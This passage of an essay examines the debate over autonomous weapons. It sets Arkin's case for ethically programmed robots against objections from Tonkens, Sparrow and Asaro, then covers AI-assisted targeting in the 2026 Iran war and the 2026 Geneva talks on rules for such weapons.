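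Umbrello and colleagues accept that the weapons would be cheap, effective and expendable, and that this could make states more willing to use them. They reply that the weapons could also deter attacks, and might even make nuclear arsenals unnecessary. But the threat they imagine includes a promise to "poison your streams, set fire to your farms", and a weapon that obeyed the laws of war would do neither. The deterrent would therefore have to rely on lawful attacks alone, or on machines without the moral programming that Umbrello and colleagues require.

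The ethicist Wendell Wallach argues in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015) that a single accidental war, or one expansionist leader who expected to lose no troops, would wipe out all the benefits of robotic weapons. That depends on the size of the war, since a border skirmish would not cancel out decades of saved lives. But he is right that we cannot detect this kind of harm by comparing robots with soldiers one situation at a time.

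In the Iran war, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). An expert told Fortune (2026) that AI had made the speed and volume of the strikes possible. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use such systems to generate as many targets as they can, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. This gives some support to the worry that automation leads to more attacks within a war. It does not show that AI made the war itself more likely, and people were still making the decisions.

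### Other ways to prevent wrongdoing

Even if autonomous weapons reduced violations, other measures might reduce them more. In *Pacifist Military Robots* (2013), a talk given the year after his article, Tonkens argued that there were more effective ways to reduce casualties and improve the moral quality of war. Training is an obvious candidate. Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes includes poor training and high turnover among commanders, both of which armies can address without robots. In the 2006 survey, about one marine in three and more than one soldier in four did not say that their leaders had clearly told them not to mistreat noncombatants. This failure of leadership would be fairly inexpensive to correct.

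Arkin doubts that such measures will be enough. In a passage that Umbrello and colleagues quote, he attributes his "pessimism in reforming human behaviour" to the long history of slaughtering civilians. This history shows that misconduct persists, but it doesn't show that training has no effect. The battlefield-ethics study in Iraq suggests that training has some effect, although it did not show that training prevents unlawful killing.

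Arkin doesn't have to show that robots are the best safeguard, because an army could use both robots and training. In the illustrative calculation, the combination results in 50 violations, fewer than either measure alone. But the better the alternatives are, the smaller the rise in fighting needed to cancel the robots' benefit. Once the soldiers are well trained, adding robots prevents only 10 violations instead of 30, so a 20% rise in fighting is enough to do so.

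Some safeguards depend on political support. WYSU (2026) reports that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically reduced it before the Iran war. Nobody has shown that a larger office would have prevented the Minab strike, but it might have checked old target lists. AI can also help catch human errors in this kind of work without being given the decision to kill. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

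### If the weapons are coming anyway

Arkin could reply that these comparisons are irrelevant. He predicts that armed forces will eventually deploy autonomous weapons. If he is right, war without them won't be an option, and the practical choice will be whether to give them an ethical governor.

Like Arkin, Tonkens wants any robots built for war to be programmed to behave ethically. But he thinks we still have to decide whether to build them, whereas Arkin, in his prediction, treats that decision as more or less settled.

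If autonomous weapons are coming whatever anyone does, that is a reason to build governors for them, but not to build the weapons themselves. Arkin's case rests on comparing the weapons with soldiers, which matters only if armies can still choose soldiers. He seems to believe that governments have some choice. In 2011 he said that he was "not averse" to an outright ban, and in 2020 he called for a moratorium until developers could show that the weapons were safe and effective. Even if governments cannot keep autonomous weapons out of war entirely, they may be able to limit their numbers or keep them out of towns.

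Arkin and Tonkens have also meant different things by ethical programming. Arkin means programming a weapon to kill only when the laws of war and its orders permit it. Tonkens argued in his 2013 talk that if we create military robots at all, we should program them to be pacifists.

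## How the article fits into the debate over killer robots

Arkin's claim already had critics when Tonkens's article appeared in August 2012. In 2010 the philosopher John Sullins had compared the evidence about soldiers' conduct with what roboticists promised for their machines. That year the British computer scientist Noel Sharkey published *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* in the same issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics* as Arkin's article. Sharkey doubted that the machines could respect distinction and proportionality, and warned that states would misuse them to carry out more targeted killings of doubtful legality. Tonkens later raised concerns about both the machines and the people using them.

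The field was still small. Canning, Dabringer and colleagues had brought Arkin, Sharkey, Sullins and Sparrow together in a book of interviews, *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2010), also interviewed in the book, was disappointed that philosophers had not organised a better response to AI and robots.

The subject soon reached a wider public. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched a campaign for a treaty. The timing is not evidence that Tonkens influenced the report or the campaign.

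Tonkens's objections to Arkin depend on facts that could change. Better sensors and software could remove his doubt about the machines, and experience could show that soldiers behave no worse alongside robots or that having robots does not lead states to fight more often. Other critics argue that autonomous weapons would be wrong even if Arkin were right on all these points.

### Objections to a perfect machine

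Sparrow, in *Killer robots* (2007), asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. The programmers could not predict the choices of a truly autonomous machine, and they may have warned the army that it would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody could fairly be blamed. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he considers it wrong to use such weapons.

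The argument is weaker against the kind of weapon Arkin designed. People choose the governor's settings and rules, so there is someone to question when the weapon kills unlawfully. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it makes unpredictable mistakes is also responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow conceded part of this in 2016. He suspected that his argument relied on a demanding idea of autonomy, and he accepted that some planned weapons would merely carry out the intentions of whoever used them.

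In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that the force is legitimate in that case. This duty holds however accurate the machine is. Many people would similarly object to software that sentenced defendants to death, even if it condemned fewer innocent people than juries do. War is a harder case, though, because soldiers already kill people they have not judged individually, for example when they shell a position they cannot see.

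Sparrow's 2016 article, *Robots and respect*, develops a third argument, about respect for the enemy. He wanted an objection that would apply only to autonomous weapons, not to remotely piloted drones, and that would hold however reliably the weapons identified their targets. He cites Tonkens's reply to Arkin only in a footnote, without discussing its arguments, although he thanks both Tonkens and Arkin for comments on drafts.

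He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him "as a subject". On this view, the principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and also to recognise the target as a person who might have had a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, nobody seems to recognise the target in this way.

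Sparrow sees the difficulty with this argument. If the weapon is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually does not know who will die, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If people can use those weapons and still respect their enemies, it is hard to see why an officer could not do the same with an autonomous weapon.

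Sparrow therefore relies on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as contempt depends partly on what a society thinks. Sparrow cites an American opinion survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people. He takes this to mean that most people think killing someone by robot treats that person "like vermin".

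The survey may have a simpler explanation. People may dislike the weapons because they expect them to malfunction, in which case better performance could change their minds. Some philosophers also question whether autonomous weapons are special. In a 2016 response to Robert Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins add that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

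Sparrow admits that if the campaign for a ban fails, public revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar, as it did with artillery and submarines. His objection would then no longer hold, so it also depends on a fact that could change, in this case public attitudes rather than how well the weapons perform.

### Tonkens's turn to pacifism

In his next paper, *Should autonomous robots be pacifists?* (2013), Tonkens observes that the debate had centred on whether autonomous weapons were compatible with the laws of war and just war theory, and on whether they would improve the moral quality of war. He finds significant problems with both approaches, even though his reply to Arkin had largely focused on the second. He asks instead whether we should program autonomous robots to be pacifists.

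He answers yes, as in his 2013 talk, meaning that such robots should not intentionally kill people or take part in war. One of his reasons is that people ought to be pacifists themselves, but he says most of his reasons do not depend on pacifism being true.

He also defends a weaker position, that states should not pursue automated warfare unless it is the most pacifist option available, they have reasonably explored the alternatives, and they are promoting peace in other ways. The facts matter again under this position, because someone who held it could accept autonomous weapons for the time being if they caused less killing than any alternative.

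### What the objections mean for a ban

If the problem is that machines cannot yet recognise a wounded fighter, governments could forbid autonomous attacks on people until tests show that they can, while still allowing attacks on submarines. Asaro's argument supports a permanent ban on letting weapons decide to kill, whatever the tests show. Sparrow makes a similar argument about respect. Critics of the campaign called a ban premature because nobody had seen the weapons in action, but he thinks this objection is weak if using them is wrong regardless of the effects.

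Tonkens's worry about how robots would affect war as a whole is harder to turn into policy. Engineers can test whether a weapon recognises surrender, but it might take years of use to learn whether such weapons make wars more frequent. By then many armies would have them, and a ban would be much harder to achieve. A government that shares this worry therefore has some reason to act early, even though the objection depends on facts not yet known.

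Arkin has generally favoured placing conditions on autonomous weapons over permanently banning them. Sparrow cites Arkin's paper on the plight of noncombatants as an example of the view that a ban is premature and of doubts that states would ever agree to one. In 2015 Arkin hoped that autonomous weapons "would never need to be used", but he also called the existing level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". By 2020 he was calling for a moratorium.

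A moratorium suits Arkin's comparative standard, because a permanent ban would exclude the weapons even if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A moratorium also requires developers to prove their case before armies use the weapons, which brings Arkin close to Tonkens's doubt about what machines can do. But it does not address Tonkens's doubts about war as a whole.

Erich Riesen's *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), also published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, is more positive. It argues that in an otherwise just war there is a strong moral reason to use autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Drones already protect their operators from being killed, but autonomous weapons would also protect soldiers from the psychological and moral harm of killing. Riesen adds that states should develop the technology because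 it could make non-lethal warfare possible, which would reduce deaths among enemy fighters and civilians.

That last argument is attractive because a commander trying to capture an enemy could expose a machine to risks they would hesitate to ask a soldier to take. But an army that could fight without killing might still choose to kill if that were cheaper or faster. Riesen also assumes that machines will reliably obey the law, so he does not answer Tonkens's doubt about whether they can. His case is more relevant to Tonkens's worry about the people who remain in war, because soldiers who do less killing have fewer chances to kill unlawfully.

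### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Before the treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

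On 21 November the governments agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) describes the outcome less favourably, as more talks until 2028 after Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations.

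On 4 September a group of government experts adopted, by consensus, a set of elements for a possible agreement. The elements define an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this definition could cover a loose network of sensors and software as well as a single robot.

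According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the elements also cover the laws of war, human judgement and control, reducing risks, and responsibility. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced late changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

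The negotiators' earlier drafts gave a good deal of attention to whether the machines can behave lawfully. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and Arkin's case still lacks evidence of that kind. Russia's delegate made a claim close to Arkin's at the preparatory meeting, saying that the weapons had "big advantages" under the laws of war. But Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, whereas Arkin wanted a moratorium.

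An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also addressed some of the human failings that worried Tonkens. It called on states to train operators, investigate possible violations and reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Under the 2025 draft, states and individuals remain accountable because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Such a rule could make a commander legally liable, but it would not resolve Sparrow's 2007 doubt that blaming him would be fair. The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on a weapon's targets, area of operation and number of attacks. A commander could meet those requirements by approving a mission in advance and leaving the individual attacks to the weapon, which would be impermissible under Asaro's argument.

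The same draft addressed respect for the enemy only indirectly, in a clause that placed civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". This wording comes from a long-standing legal clause, which Sparrow mentions as a possible basis for a ban.

The Red Cross objected that the July draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and proposed such a ban. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its reasons are mainly practical. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of unlawfully harming civilians or wounded or surrendering fighters. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. Sparrow's argument from respect would support a ban even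 without those risks, but it would also rule out an autonomous attack on a warship with its crew aboard, which the Red Cross proposal would permit.

The talks concern only the conduct of war, so it is unsurprising that the 2025 draft did not address whether autonomous weapons would make states more willing to go to war. The draft also did not address whether armies could prevent more wrongdoing by other means, such as training their soldiers better. The talks can therefore address Tonkens's doubts about the machines, and some of his concerns about the people using them, without settling whether war as a whole would become more ethical.
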